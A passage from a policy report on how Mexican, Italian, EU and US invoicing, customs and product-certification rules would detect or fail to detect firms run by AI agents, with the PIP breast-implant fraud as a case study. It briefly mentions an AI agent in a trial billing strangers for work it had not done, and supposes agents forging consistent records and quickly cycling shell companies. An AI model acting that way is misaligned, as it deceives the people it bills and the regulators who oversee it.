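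A firm without a seal can still deliver heaters, but it can't give the hardware chain a valid invoice. The heaters cost the chain 70,000 pesos after tax with an invoice and the full 116,000 without one, so the importer would have to cut its price by about 40% to make up the difference. Most business customers would buy elsewhere, and they would notice the problem as soon as an invoice failed to arrive. Suspending the seal can therefore end a firm's sales to other businesses within days, without SAT contacting its customers.

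Households can't deduct a heater, so they have no such reason to stop buying. A firm that kept selling to them without issuing invoices would break the law, but its customers might not notice.

SAT is also slow to suspend a seal. Its *Atención al Contribuyente y Cumplimiento Voluntario* (2026), a presentation to accountants, describes up to 12 months of emails, text messages and interviews before SAT suspends the seal of a firm that has missed returns or reported too little. From January to May 2026, SAT took nearly 11.9 million actions under this programme. Most were messages, and apparently only 3,514 were suspensions or cancellations. The delay helps a small business with a disorganised bookkeeper, but an automated firm could open, sell and close within those 12 months.

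The total number of lost seals is much larger. *Indicadores fiscales y de cumplimiento tributario* (2026), from Mexico's institute of public accountants (IMCP), counts 54,379 taxpayers who had lost their seals and not fixed the problem by 1 January 2026. Many of these are probably businesses that had already closed. For comparison, Mexico has about 2.6 million registered companies, though the 54,379 also include individuals in business.

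### Invoices for goods that never existed

An authorised provider checks the form of an invoice, not whether the goods it lists exist. Checking the goods would be impossible at this scale. Mexican taxpayers issued 11.4 billion invoices in 2025, about 31 million a day, and SAT completed 49,454 audits.

Some companies take advantage of this by selling invoices instead of goods. Solución Factible's *List of taxpayers with alleged simulated operations* describes how a shell company issues the invoice and a real business deducts the expense, although it received nothing. An invoice for 1 million pesos of consulting could save the buyer up to 460,000 pesos in tax, far more than the shell company needs to charge. The invoice passes the automatic checks because both companies are registered, the seal is valid and the sums are correct.

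The same weakness would apply to an agent like the one in Bottleneck Labs' trial, which billed strangers for work it hadn't done. If it had a Mexican seal and the strangers' tax numbers, its bills would probably come back with SAT's seal and look more convincing.

SAT's main response is Article 69-B of the code. According to a bulletin from the customs broker Gomsa, the article targets companies that issue invoices without the assets, staff, infrastructure or capacity to supply what they bill for. SAT names a suspect publicly and gives it a chance to prove that its sales were real. El Cronista's *Confirmado el SAT exhibe a seis empresas que simularon operaciones millonarias* reports on six companies that had 15 working days to prove theirs were. None convinced the auditors, and all six went on the final list.

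The shell company may have stopped trading by then, so the list matters more to its customers. IMCP's *Noticias Fiscales 2026-155* (2026) explains that SAT publishes the names so that buyers can reverse the tax benefit by filing an amended return. A buyer that neither does this nor proves it received the goods can lose its own seal. Real businesses therefore have a strong reason to check their suppliers, and Gomsa advises its clients to consult the lists before dealing with anyone.

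| Status under Article 69-B, 28 February 2026 | Taxpayers |
| --- | --- |
| On the final list | 11,422 |
| Under suspicion, not yet decided | 912 |
| Proved to SAT that their sales were real | 340 |
| Won in court | 1,651 |

Under a reform that took effect on 1 January 2026, an invoice must cover a real transaction, and the tax code treats any other invoice as false (IDC, 2025). This should make sellers of false invoices easier to punish, but the provider's software still can't check whether a consultant gave any advice.

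SAT can also refuse a seal to a new company if its controlling shareholder controls another company that lost its seal for false invoices and hasn't resolved the problem. This makes it harder for an owner to replace a company that has lost its seal, unless the owner finds a new stand-in shareholder each time.

### When SAT is wrong

A suspended firm has 40 working days to ask SAT to reconsider, and SAT must restore the seal the day after it receives the request. The seal then works until SAT decides, normally within ten working days. If SAT asks for more evidence and the firm takes all the time allowed, the decision can take about five weeks. An honest firm may lose only a day or two of sales this way, but a dishonest firm whose AI agent files the request within minutes can keep issuing invoices for most of those five weeks.

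If the firm misses the deadline or fails to persuade SAT, it loses the seal. Getting to court can then take time. In 2018, under an earlier version of the rules, the Supreme Court held that a firm could not challenge a notice cancelling its seal in an annulment suit, because the notice was not a final act (Semanario Judicial de la Federación's *Sello digital*, 2018). The firm could first apply to SAT for a new certificate. The firm can also get free help from Prodecon, the public defender for taxpayers, whose job includes protecting them from improper action by SAT.

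Taxpayers won about 15% of the Article 69-B cases that have ended, mostly in court. Some may have won on procedure rather than because their sales were real, but the share is high enough to make the right to appeal important.

An honest automated firm could find it unusually hard to prove that its invoices are genuine, because it has no staff and may own almost nothing. The code counts a firm's indirect capacity, such as a rented warehouse. The heater importer could produce customs documents, storage bills and delivery records from companies that have no reason to lie for it. A consultancy run by AI agents would have only its computing bills and the reports it sold. Those reports are weaker evidence than they used to be, because an AI agent could write a year's worth of plausible ones in an afternoon to support false invoices.

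### What Italy gained

Italy offers better evidence on whether this kind of system reduces unpaid tax. Since 1 January 2019, nearly all Italian businesses have had to send their invoices, including those for sales to households, through a government exchange. According to the OECD's *Electronic Invoicing in Italy* (2021), the exchange rejects invoices with formal errors and sends the rest to the buyer and the tax authority. The authority compares the VAT that businesses charge with the VAT they pay. IBFD's *Digital VAT Reporting in the EU* (2025) says that the authority can monitor transactions in real time.

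One target was missing trader fraud, in which a company buys goods from another EU country free of VAT, sells them in Italy with VAT added, and disappears before handing over the tax. The foreign seller normally reports the export, but the buyer doesn't report the import. If exporters report far more trade than Italian importers do, some of the difference is probably fraud.

Economists used this gap to measure the effect of the new system by comparing monthly trade figures for thousands of products in 2018 and 2019. For some products, the Italian buyer pays the VAT directly to the state, so the seller never holds any tax to steal. These products were already safe from the fraud and served as a control group. The table converts the study's average gaps from logarithms to percentages.

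| | Exports to Italy compared with imports that Italy recorded, 2018 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary products | 30% higher | 7% higher |
| Products already safe from the fraud | 3% higher | 3% lower |

Electronic invoices caused only part of that fall, since the gap also narrowed a little for the control group. When the economists compared each product only with itself, from the same exporting country, they found that the system had reduced the ratio of exports to imports by about 7%. They estimated that this was worth €2.2 to €2.6 billion a year in VAT, against running costs of €10 to €20 million. In a second comparison, with four EU countries that had no such system, they found a larger effect.

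The design is fairly convincing, although fraudsters may have rushed to do more business in 2018 before the rules changed, which would exaggerate the fall. Italy also changed some other reporting rules in 2019. The government's own figures are similar. VATupdate's *European Commission authorizes Italy to apply mandatory B2B e-invoicing* (2021) cites an official estimate of about €2 billion from better VAT compliance, and another €945 million that Italy recovered by stopping false VAT credits.

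The share of VAT due that goes unpaid has fallen much further. The figures up to 2018 come from *Evasione fiscale in calo* (Valfrè, 2025), and the later ones from *Aggiornamento delle stime sull’evasione fiscale* (Amati, 2026).

| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 (provisional) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27.0% | 23.4% | 22.3% | 21.6% | 19.8% | 18.4% | 19.7% |

Electronic invoices don't explain all of this. The largest fall came in 2018, when the system covered only sales to public bodies and, from July, fuel. Valfrè gives electronic invoices the most credit but also mentions two rules that make certain buyers pay VAT directly to the state. Amati thinks it is too early to say whether the rise in 2023 marks a change of direction. Even with the government receiving nearly every invoice, about a fifth of the VAT due went unpaid, partly because a business can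 still sell for cash without issuing an invoice, or declare the tax and not pay it.

The most relevant lesson for automated firms is that electronic invoices can help a tax office detect fraud quickly. A missing trader has to close before anyone adds up its sales, and an AI agent could open and close companies faster than people do. A tax office that sees each invoice could notice within days that a month-old company had sold millions of euros' worth of phones. With yearly returns, the company would be gone before its first return was due.

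### The EU in 2030

The EU plans to apply the same idea to trade between its members. Businesses now send their tax offices periodic summaries of what they sell to businesses in other EU countries. From 1 July 2030, they will have to issue electronic invoices for these sales and report the details of each one, under a package called VAT in the Digital Age that the member states adopted in March 2025. The invoice will normally be due within ten days of the sale. The data will go into a central system where tax offices can match one country's sales with another's purchases.

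Since April 2025, EU countries have also been able to require electronic invoices for domestic sales without the special permission Italy had to obtain. Countries that already had their own real-time systems must bring them into line with the EU's by 1 January 2035.

The plan gives tax offices more information but doesn't give them a power like Mexico's to approve invoices. It also leaves out cross-border sales to households, and domestic sales unless a country adds them. An automated firm that sold an app to households across Europe would report its total sales for each country under a separate scheme.

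### One name and a yearly return

An American company gets its tax number, called an employer identification number, from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The application must name a "responsible party", the individual who controls, manages or directs the company and its money. Unless the applicant is a government body, the responsible party must be a human. The company must report a change of responsible party within 60 days.

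This is more than Delaware requires on an LLC's certificate, but the IRS checks little more than whether the name matches a taxpayer number. It often issues the new number online within minutes. Each responsible party can get only one new number a day, which would slow an owner who wanted a thousand companies, but a single stand-in could still collect over 300 in a year.

After that, the IRS sees few individual transactions. The United States has no VAT, and a business can deduct an expense without a government-approved invoice. The heater importer's card processor would report the importer's total card sales to the IRS after the end of the year. The importer would report paying an individual freelancer $2,000 or more, but usually not payments to another company, such as its warehouse. The IRS would not learn which factory had made the heaters unless it audited the importer.

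| | When the tax office learns of a sale | What it learns | Can it stop sales? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mexico | As the seller issues the invoice | Seller, goods, price and any business buyer | Yes, to businesses, by suspending the seal |
| Italy | When the invoice passes through the exchange | Much the same | It can reject a defective invoice |
| EU plan, from July 2030 | Normally within ten days | The same, for sales to businesses in other EU countries | No |
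| United States | After the end of the year | Mostly totals | No |

### Reading an automated firm's invoices

With a system like Mexico's, a tax office could follow an automated firm's growth almost day by day. It would see what the firm bought from Mexican suppliers and which businesses bought from it. The Chinese factory wouldn't issue a Mexican invoice, but the tax office could use the customs number on the importer's invoices to find the import declaration. Sales to households would mostly appear under a generic code for the general public.

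SAT may also be better placed than any other body in this report to find firms that have no staff. Mexican employers must issue an electronic receipt when they pay wages, so officials could search for companies with large sales and no payroll. The results would include many firms that hire workers through another company, and an automated firm could escape detection by paying one person to do nothing. SAT still has its own reason to look, because automated firms pay almost no wages and, according to IMCP, tax withheld from wages brought in 46% of Mexico's income tax in 2025.

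A product safety regulator could use the same data. If heaters from one importer started catching fire, the invoices would show which shops had bought them and how many each had bought, so a recall could begin that day. Tax secrecy laws would often block this, because they let officials share such records only for certain purposes. A legislature could add recalling dangerous products to those purposes without requiring firms to report anything new.

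Invoices are much less useful for working out what a firm is trying to do. A heater with a faulty thermostat has the same product code as one that works, although a sudden drop in the import price might be a clue. Services are harder still to tell apart, because an AI agent that schedules household heating and one that sends spam could buy the same computing from the same supplier, with the same brief description on both invoices.

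## Customs: the end of the US exemption for small parcels

The United States does not have electronic invoices like Mexico's, so the customs declaration may be its only detailed official record of what an importer buys abroad. Until 2025, foreign sellers could avoid most of that declaration by sending goods in parcels worth up to $800, which entered free of duty. More than a billion parcels a year arrived this way. The exemption now covers little beyond small gifts, and the customs service has also begun to ask who owns the companies that import.

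### Answering for a container

Suppose the heater importer pays its Chinese factory $20 each for 2,000 heaters, or $40,000 in total, and they arrive in one container. Imports worth more than $2,500 generally need a formal entry, a full declaration to U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The entry needs an importer of record, who is responsible for the declaration and owes the duty. This role can go to the owner or buyer of the goods, or to a licensed customs broker they appoint. A company can fill it, so an automated firm could be its own importer of record.

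The importer also needs a customs bond, in which an insurance company promises to pay CBP if the importer doesn't. Regular importers usually buy a continuous bond, which covers everything they bring in over a year. CBP normally sets the amount at 10% of a year's duties, taxes and fees, with a minimum of $50,000. If the duty on heaters were 30%, the importer would owe $12,000 on this container, and the smallest bond would cover four times that amount.

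Most importers hire a broker to file the declaration. An individual broker must be a US citizen and pass an exam, so an AI agent can't hold the licence. A brokerage company must have a licensed person who exercises "responsible supervision and control" over its customs work. US law therefore requires a qualified human to oversee this work, whereas a company's registered agent or named representative needs no expertise. But the licensed person doesn't have to read every declaration, and a broker could have AI agents prepare thousands of them.

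An importer's employees or officers can file its declarations without a licence. An automated firm may have neither, so it would probably need a broker.

### What officers see

The shipping line gives CBP a manifest, a list of the cargo on board. The importer's declaration adds the type of goods, their value and origin, and a code for the manufacturer or shipper. CBP's *Heightened Import Disclosures for Supply Chain Visibility* (2026) says that the code is a poor identifier. It comes from the name and address on the invoice, so it can change over time, and several companies can share the same code. If CBP used the code to find every importer that buys from a factory that makes faulty heaters, it could miss some and wrongly include others.

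Officers examine very few shipments. Estimates for sea containers are usually around 5% or lower, and many of the examined containers only go through a scanner. If CBP chose 5% of containers at random, an importer that brought in one a month would expect an examination about once in 20 months. But CBP selects shipments that look risky, so an importer with a clean record might wait much longer. A scan would show that the boxes contain heaters, but not which thermostat the heaters have.

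CBP can also demand an importer's records later and audit them, though an automated firm's agents would have written those records. To help verify declarations, CBP is considering whether to ask for the documents that the foreign exporter gave to customs in its own country. If the factory told Chinese customs that the heaters cost $20 each and the importer declared $10, CBP would have good evidence of fraud. But the importer would probably hand over the Chinese document, and CBP asks in its notice how to be sure that it was unaltered. So far CBP has only asked the public for comments, which were due by 1 December 2026.

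### A billion parcels a year

Congress created the exemption for small imports in 1938, with a limit of $1, because collecting a few cents of duty cost more than it raised. It increased the limit to $5 in 1978, $200 in 1993 and $800 in 2016. According to CBP's *Indefinite Suspension of the De Minimis Exemption for Merchandise* (2026), the number of exempt parcels rose from 139 million in 2015 to over 1.36 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, or about 3.7 million a day. Online shopping, the higher limit and the pandemic all contributed.

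The limit applied to what one person imported in one day. If the heater firm's factory posted each $50 heater directly to the household that ordered it, the household could count as the person importing. The firm could sell all 2,000 heaters this way without a bond or a formal entry, although the rules prohibited splitting a single order to avoid duty.

CBP often released these parcels based on a shipping document alone. The agency says this information often did not identify who had sent the parcel across the border, who would finally receive it or what was inside. An officer had to review each parcel and decide whether to release it, which may have been manageable at the parcel volumes of the 1990s.

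In 2019 CBP opened a voluntary electronic route, Entry Type 86, that collected more data. CBP specialists estimate that parcels on this route involved 34.8 million violations in the 2024 fiscal year. That is one violation for every 39 exempt parcels across all routes, and the rate on the electronic route must have been higher because only some exempt parcels used it. Many declarations understated the value, gave the wrong type of goods, or lacked something that another agency required. The additional data helped CBP find illegal goods, but there were still too many parcels for it to deal with them all.

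### The exemption ends

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2 May 2025 | President Trump ended the exemption for goods from China |
| 4 July 2025 | A new law repealed it for all countries from July 2027 |
| 29 August 2025 | An executive order suspended it for all countries in the meantime |
| 20 February 2026 | The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs; he renewed the suspension the same day |
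| 24 June 2026 | CBP suspended the exemption under its own powers |
| 13 August 2026 | The Court of International Trade upheld Trump's suspension |

The two court rulings on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act appear compatible. Law360's *Trade Court Fine With Trump Ending De Minimis Tariff Break* explains that the trade court allowed the President to revoke the exemption under this law even though it doesn't authorise tariffs on its own. BNN Bloomberg's *Trump allowed to suspend de minimis exemption, U.S. court rules* (2026) reports that the court rejected a challenge to his authority. A higher court could still disagree, but CBP's June rule rests on separate customs legislation and the repeal takes effect in July 2027, so importers would be unwise to plan for the exemption's return.

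CBP considered keeping the exemption and just asking for more information, as it had proposed in January 2025. It rejected this partly because processing the information would cost money and bring in no duty. It also argued that the original reason for the exemption no longer applied, because electronic filing had made duty cheap to collect. That seems right, but a government that mainly wanted to know who was sending what could have required the data without the duty.

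Low-value imports now need their own declaration, usually a simpler one called an informal entry. Lopez (2026), in *New CBP rules suspend duty-free on low-value shipments*, reports that genuine gifts worth up to $100 remain exempt from duty. For mailed parcels, BDO's *CBP Suspends De Minimis Exemption and Introduces New Postal Entry Requirements* explains that only an importer or a licensed broker may file, and CBP needs a bond before it releases the goods. CBP appears to have extended the deadline for some of these requirements, since PRIA's *Customs Keeps Using Old International Mail Duty Worksheet* lists a later notice on delayed compliance.

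A post office can now refuse a parcel long before it reaches an American customs officer. *Sending packages to the U.S* says that Canada Post can accept a parcel for the United States only with a 13-character code proving that the sender has paid the duty. Staff can turn away any parcel without a code, so they don't need to judge the goods or the sender.

The rules for small imports are still changing. NoticeWatch's *Low-Value Shipments* (2026) summarises an October proposal that would change what importers must file for goods worth up to $2,500 and require bonds for some of them. The public can comment until 7 December 2026.

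### Where the parcels went

The Universal Postal Union, the United Nations agency for postal services, reported that postal traffic to the United States fell by about 80% when the exemption was suspended, as postal services in dozens of countries stopped accepting parcels bound there. Much of the drop came from a temporary failure to prepare for the new rules, so it is weak evidence of how many parcels people send now.

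The longer-term effect is harder to establish. CBP states in its June 2026 rule that there has been "no reduction in the overwhelming volume of low-value shipments", but its latest count is from the 2024 fiscal year, before the suspension. The rule also gives no totals for duties collected or goods seized since then. CBP probably now receives more data on each parcel, because the new declarations require it. It is unclear whether officers catch more dangerous goods as a result.

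Some of the trade moved to American warehouses. When the exemption for Chinese goods ended in May 2025, the shopping platform Temu said US-based sellers would handle all its American sales and ship from within the country. Goods sold this way mostly arrive in bulk, which makes a customs officer's job easier. A single container can hold all 2,000 heaters and has one importer of record, who can't be a household unfamiliar with customs law.

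### Importers that disappear

An importer of record helps CBP collect duties only if CBP can find it when the final bill is due, which can be years after the goods arrive. Some of the best-known failures to collect involved crawfish, garlic and honey from China in the early 2000s. These foods carried antidumping duties, which are extra duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. An importer pays an estimated duty when the goods arrive, and the government sets the final rate later. Until 2006, importers that bought from new Chinese exporters could provide a bond instead of paying the estimate in cash. By the time CBP sent the final bills, many importers had vanished or had no assets, and their bonds often didn't cover what they owed.

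Congress closed that loophole, but importers still owe the difference when the final rate is higher than the estimate. GAO estimated in 2016 that about $2.3 billion in antidumping and similar duties on imports from 2001 to 2014 was still unpaid. CBP did not expect to collect most of it.

More recent figures cover all kinds of duty owed by foreign importers. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reports that CBP's audits found $1.16 billion in lost revenue between January 2020 and August 2026. CBP recovered about $35.7 million, or 3%. Not all of these importers had disappeared, and some may have refused to pay. Audits reach only a small share of importers, so the true loss is probably larger.

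As with Italy's missing traders, AI agents could open and close such companies faster than people do, perhaps closing them before CBP has reviewed their first declarations.

A small bond works well when an honest importer goes bankrupt owing one month's duty, but much less well when an importer has understated its duty all year. Suppose an importer pays $500,000 in duty a year and therefore has a $50,000 bond. If CBP later finds that the importer misdescribed that year's goods and owes another $1 million, the insurer pays $50,000 and CBP has to recover the other $950,000 from the importer.

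*Strengthening Customs Enforcement*, a White House executive order from June 2026, directs CBP to raise the minimum bond. It would also stop foreign importers from using continuous bonds unless CBP is satisfied that they will pay. Otherwise, they would need a bond for each shipment, which normally covers at least the value of the goods plus the duty. For the container of heaters, that would mean a $52,000 bond for one shipment instead of a $50,000 bond for a year.

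The order explains why foreign importers are a particular problem. Their assets and managers are abroad, and under the revenue rule, courts in one country generally won't collect another country's taxes. Penalties often depend on the value of the goods, so a seller of $50 parcels risks little on each one.

The order would also require importers to stay in "good standing", which depends partly on the record of their affiliates. Like the card networks' lists of dropped merchants, this requirement could catch an owner who starts again with a second company, if CBP knows that the two companies are connected.

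### Checking the owner

CBP turned part of the order into a rule in November 2026. From 5 January 2027, a foreign importer must either pass a security programme called CTPAT, which includes a visit by CBP officers, or use a broker that has passed it. According to Newsroom America, a company counts as a US importer if American citizens or permanent residents own at least 51% of it, or if it directly owns significant American real estate that is free of debt.

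Brokers have to check this before they file. They must look at documents such as company charters and financial statements, keep them for five years and stop filing for a client that doesn't qualify, unless the broker has itself passed CTPAT. A careless broker previously risked losing its licence or being fined up to $30,000. CBP can now also seek penalties under the main customs fraud law, and these can be much higher. This gives brokers a strong reason to turn away clients they don't understand.

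For importers, the broker's check partly replaces the ownership reports that FinCEN no longer requires from American companies. Bayern describes a ring of companies with no human owner. Software can't be an American citizen, so such a ring would presumably count as foreign under the rule unless it bought a warehouse.

Paying a stand-in is an easier way around the rule. An American could hold 51% of the company on paper while a foreign owner takes the money, and a charter would not reveal the arrangement. But the stand-in would have a legal claim to that share, which is riskier for the hidden owner than having someone who only signs forms or attends an interview.

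CBP has also become stricter about contact details. Shapiro's *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), a customs broker's guide, says that since 18 September CBP has been cancelling importer numbers based on incomplete or inaccurate information. The address, email and telephone number must belong to the importer, not to its broker or registered agent. An automated firm whose only address is its registered agent's office in Delaware would not meet this requirement. It could rent an office, even an unstaffed one, but CBP could then visit it.

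The STAT Trade Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026) reports that the Airforwarders Association, which represents freight companies, has asked CBP to wait until July 2027 because of the costs and possible disruption. Brokers can already ask for an extension, but only until 6 May.

CBP can sometimes pursue the people behind an importer too. In *United States v. Trek Leather* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a penalty against the owner of a company that had understated the value of imported suits. The owner was not the importer of record but had personally helped bring the suits in. An owner whose AI agents made all the arrangements could argue that this precedent doesn't apply. American companies that buy the goods can also be liable if they knowingly help an importer avoid duty, but they usually owe nothing if they didn't know about it.

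### The EU makes platforms responsible

The EU received even more small parcels: about 4.6 billion worth up to €150 arrived in 2024, roughly nine in ten of them from China. *Explaining de minimis* (Rijo, 2026) describes the removal of the duty-free threshold in both the EU and the United States. EU governments agreed to charge a flat duty of €3 per item from July 2026 until a larger customs reform is ready.

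The European Commission proposed that reform in 2023. It would treat the online platform that arranges a sale, rather than the household, as the importer. The platform would owe the duty and have to make sure the goods meet EU rules. American platforms mostly avoid such responsibility, and CBP has only asked the public whether importers should have to name the marketplace used for a sale.

The reform could greatly affect the heater firm. It would give a marketplace a financial reason to act on the complaints and returns it sees. A foreign firm selling from its own website would avoid the marketplace but would generally need a customs representative in the EU who shares its liability for the duty. Few would accept that risk for a company nobody could describe to them.

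The Commission also plans a central data hub to replace the separate systems that national customs services use. If customs officers in Rotterdam refuse a firm, it can currently try a port in another country, where officers may not know about the first attempt. The hub would let them see that attempt. It could also help officers notice that 50 small importers in different countries all buy from one factory and use the same agent. In the Commission's original timetable, the hub would open for online sales in 2028 and become compulsory for all importers in 2038, which is a long wait given how quickly automated firms could spread.

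### Letting someone else import

Goods have to cross a border, where a customs officer can stop them, but the firm selling them can have someone else import them.

| How the heater firm gets its stock | Importer of record | What CBP learns about the heater firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports the heaters itself | The heater firm | Its name, contact details and shipments; its broker checks the owners |
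| Has the factory deliver them with duty paid | The factory, or a broker | Possibly only the address of the warehouse |
| Buys them from an American wholesaler | The wholesaler | Nothing |

The January rule will make the second arrangement harder, because the factory will need to pass CTPAT or find a broker that has. CBP is also asking whether importers should name the party that will ultimately receive the goods, which could again reveal the heater firm's involvement. But this would rarely work with a wholesaler, which may import 10,000 heaters before it knows who will buy them. CBP can still check the heaters and hold the wholesaler responsible for the duty, but it can't learn from the declaration that an automated firm will sell them.

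Services have no importer of record. An American household can download a heating app from a company in the Marshall Islands without CBP learning that the company exists. An internet-connected heater is also partly a service. A customs officer could inspect it and find nothing wrong, and a month later the firm's agents could send it new software that lets it run hotter.

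## Product certification: the PIP breast implants

A customs scan can't show which thermostat a heater contains, so governments rely mainly on checks done before a product ships. The maker, a private certifier or a state agency carries them out, depending on the product. The best-known failure of private certification involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for about nine years while a certifier kept approving its quality system. People ran PIP, but the checks it passed were mostly of documents, and AI agents could produce those far more easily than PIP's staff did.

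### Declaration, certificate or licence

For many products, the maker declares that the product meets the rules. To sell an electric heater in the EU, for example, the maker compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the heater, without needing an outsider to examine it first.

Riskier products need a certificate from a private company, which EU law calls a notified body. National authorities appoint these certifiers, but the maker chooses one and pays it. *Situation Update on Checking Procedures* (2012), co-written by Afssaps, then France's health products agency, describes the process for implants. The certifier reviewed the design, audited the factory and then usually came back once a year. The maker had to tell the certifier in advance about any change, including a new raw material.

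The strictest control is a government licence, which both the EU and the United States require for medicines, but they differ on silicone breast implants. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve them, and it never approved PIP's. This doesn't prove that the FDA would have noticed the wrong silicone, since the agency kept nearly all silicone implants off the market from 1992 to 2006.

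| | EU | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker's declaration | Electric heaters, most toys, simple bandages | Computer monitors and many other electronics without a radio transmitter |
| Private certifier | Gas boilers, medical devices above the lowest risk class | Phones, Wi-Fi routers |
| Government licence | Medicines | Medicines, silicone breast implants |

US federal law generally requires none of the three for a plain electric heater.

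### Twelve passed audits

PIP's certifier was TÜV Rheinland, a German company. Afssaps lists 12 TÜV audits at PIP between July 1997 and January 2010, and PIP passed them all. Eight took place after PIP began selling silicone implants in France in 2001. TÜV announced its visits in advance and examined procedures and documents, not the contents of the implants. The last audit ended seven weeks before state inspectors discovered the fraud.

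The approved design used a medical gel from the supplier NuSil. According to Afssaps' *Silicone filled breast implants manufactured by POLY IMPLANT PROSTHESE (PIP)* (2010), PIP had filled most of the implants it made since 2001 with a different gel. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, said in a statement that he had always used PIP's own gel in its smooth and textured implants, but NuSil's in some other models.

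State officials missed the fraud too. Afssaps suspended sales of PIP's silicone implants in December 2000 and lifted the suspension four months later, after PIP sent more test results. In June 2001, its inspectors spent two days at the factory. They found a batch in which PIP had mixed the two parts of the NuSil gel in the wrong proportions, but no sign of any other gel. Afssaps also asked PIP to send five implants for testing, and the results were similar to those for other brands.

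If at least half of the stock contained the wrong gel and those five implants were picked at random, the chance that all five would contain the right gel was about 3% at most. PIP may well have picked them itself, although the fraud could also have been smaller in 2001.

*PIP Breast Implants* (2013), by ANSM, the agency that replaced Afssaps, estimates that 30,000 women in France had these implants when sales stopped in March 2010. Worldwide estimates usually range from 300,000 to 400,000. By the end of 2012, surgeons had removed the implants of nearly 15,000 women in France. For 10,900 of them this was only a precaution, but 21% of that group turned out to have a failed implant or another problem. Experts did not find that the implants had caused cancer.

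### How the fraud came out

Surgeons were the first to notice problems with the implants. They and other health professionals reported 5 ruptured PIP implants to Afssaps in 2007, 21 in 2008 and 29 in 2009. One surgeon in Marseille sent 13 incident reports in two years and asked for information about the gel's chemistry.

Even so, PIP hardly stood out in the official figures. By the end of 2009, health professionals had reported ruptures in 0.11% of its silicone implants, slightly below the 0.12% for a competitor, Sebbin. PIP itself had reported many more, which brought the total to 0.61%. Afssaps attributed this to over-reporting, because most other makers reported nothing. Many surgeons also reported nothing until the scandal broke. In the 21 months after the ban, hospitals and health professionals reported 11 times as many incidents as in the previous nine years.

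In November 2009, an expert adviser sent Afssaps more specific evidence, photographs of containers of another raw material. One label showed PIP's name and town. Afssaps doesn't say who took the photographs, but the photographer probably had access to the site.

Afssaps asked PIP about its suppliers, and PIP named only NuSil. In February 2010, officials noticed that parts of PIP's documents didn't match and decided to inspect the factory. They gave five days' notice because the inspection department did not yet suspect fraud. *The great French breast implant scandal* (Sage, Huet and Rosnoblet, 2012) reports that the inspectors nevertheless found six discarded containers of industrial silicone lined up along an outside wall. They uncovered the fraud on the second day. An employee later emailed the agency to explain how he used to make the gel.

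Others had noticed problems much earlier.

| When | Who | What they knew | Did the French agency know? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | The FDA | It had inspected PIP and sent a warning letter | PIP left this out when it described its position in the United States |
| August 2001 | Australia's regulator | PIP answered its questions badly, and it suspected a quality problem | Yes; it replied with the results of its June inspection |
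| 2006 | Courts in England | 28 people had filed complaints about weak implant shells | No |
| 2008 | The surgeon in Marseille | Implants were rupturing early | Yes, but it took until March 2010 to answer an email he sent that November |

If one office had received all of this, it would probably have inspected PIP years earlier. The law required TÜV to send its audit reports to the authorities only if they asked.

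### What TÜV should have done

Many of the women sued TÜV because PIP had become insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, according to a summary by Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers.

In February 2017, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the maker's business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not meet the rules, the certifier had to act. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also expected certifiers to use "all due diligence", while leaving them some discretion over how. Under this reading, a certifier could go for years without opening an implant if it saw no sign of a problem, and a careful fraudster would try to hide any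 signs. The CJEU left it to national law whether a certifier must compensate patients, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

French courts took ten years to reach a different result. Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) recounts that a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed this, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the reversal in 2018. Several appeal courts heard the cases again in 2021. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that these courts' decisions differed greatly.

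In May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) held that when there are signs of a problem, a certifier must check the devices or the maker's records of raw material purchases, or make unannounced visits. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the court confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, caution and vigilance.

Checking the purchase records would have been an easy first step. In most years PIP sold between 7,000 and 10,000 silicone implants in France alone, which should have taken a predictable amount of gel. A certifier could have compared that amount with what PIP had bought from NuSil.

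### Surprise visits and bought samples

The European Commission responded to the scandal in 2013 by recommending that certifiers make unannounced audits at least once every three years and test samples. The recommendation wasn't binding. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes the doubt that the 2017 judgment created. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years. During the audit, the certifier must test a sample of recent products or of work in progress. It can also take samples from the market.

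State inspections are much rarer. In 2011 Afssaps had the equivalent of six full-time inspectors for medical devices, who made 92 inspections. France had several thousand makers and distributors. If there were 3,000, each could expect a visit about once every 33 years. PIP received three between 1996 and 2010, so it was inspected more often than most.

In the United States, private certifiers approve phones and other radio devices for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and later have to retest some of them. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026) mentions a retesting quota of 5% of approvals, as well as companies that don't cooperate when a certifier asks for samples. A company that supplies its own sample can choose a good one, as PIP probably did in 2001.

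The heater importer might face more frequent factory visits than PIP did. UL, an American certifier whose mark appears on many heaters, visits factories unannounced, usually about four times a year. But the importer needs that mark only if a marketplace, shop or insurer asks for it.

### When AI writes the records

A certifier can check a company's documents for contradictions. PIP's staff had to invent a paper trail for gel they hadn't used, and their mistakes helped prompt the 2010 inspection. An AI agent could write matching purchase orders, batch records and test results for thousands of implants without contradicting itself. The certifier might also use AI to look for contradictions, but a well-made forgery would contain none.

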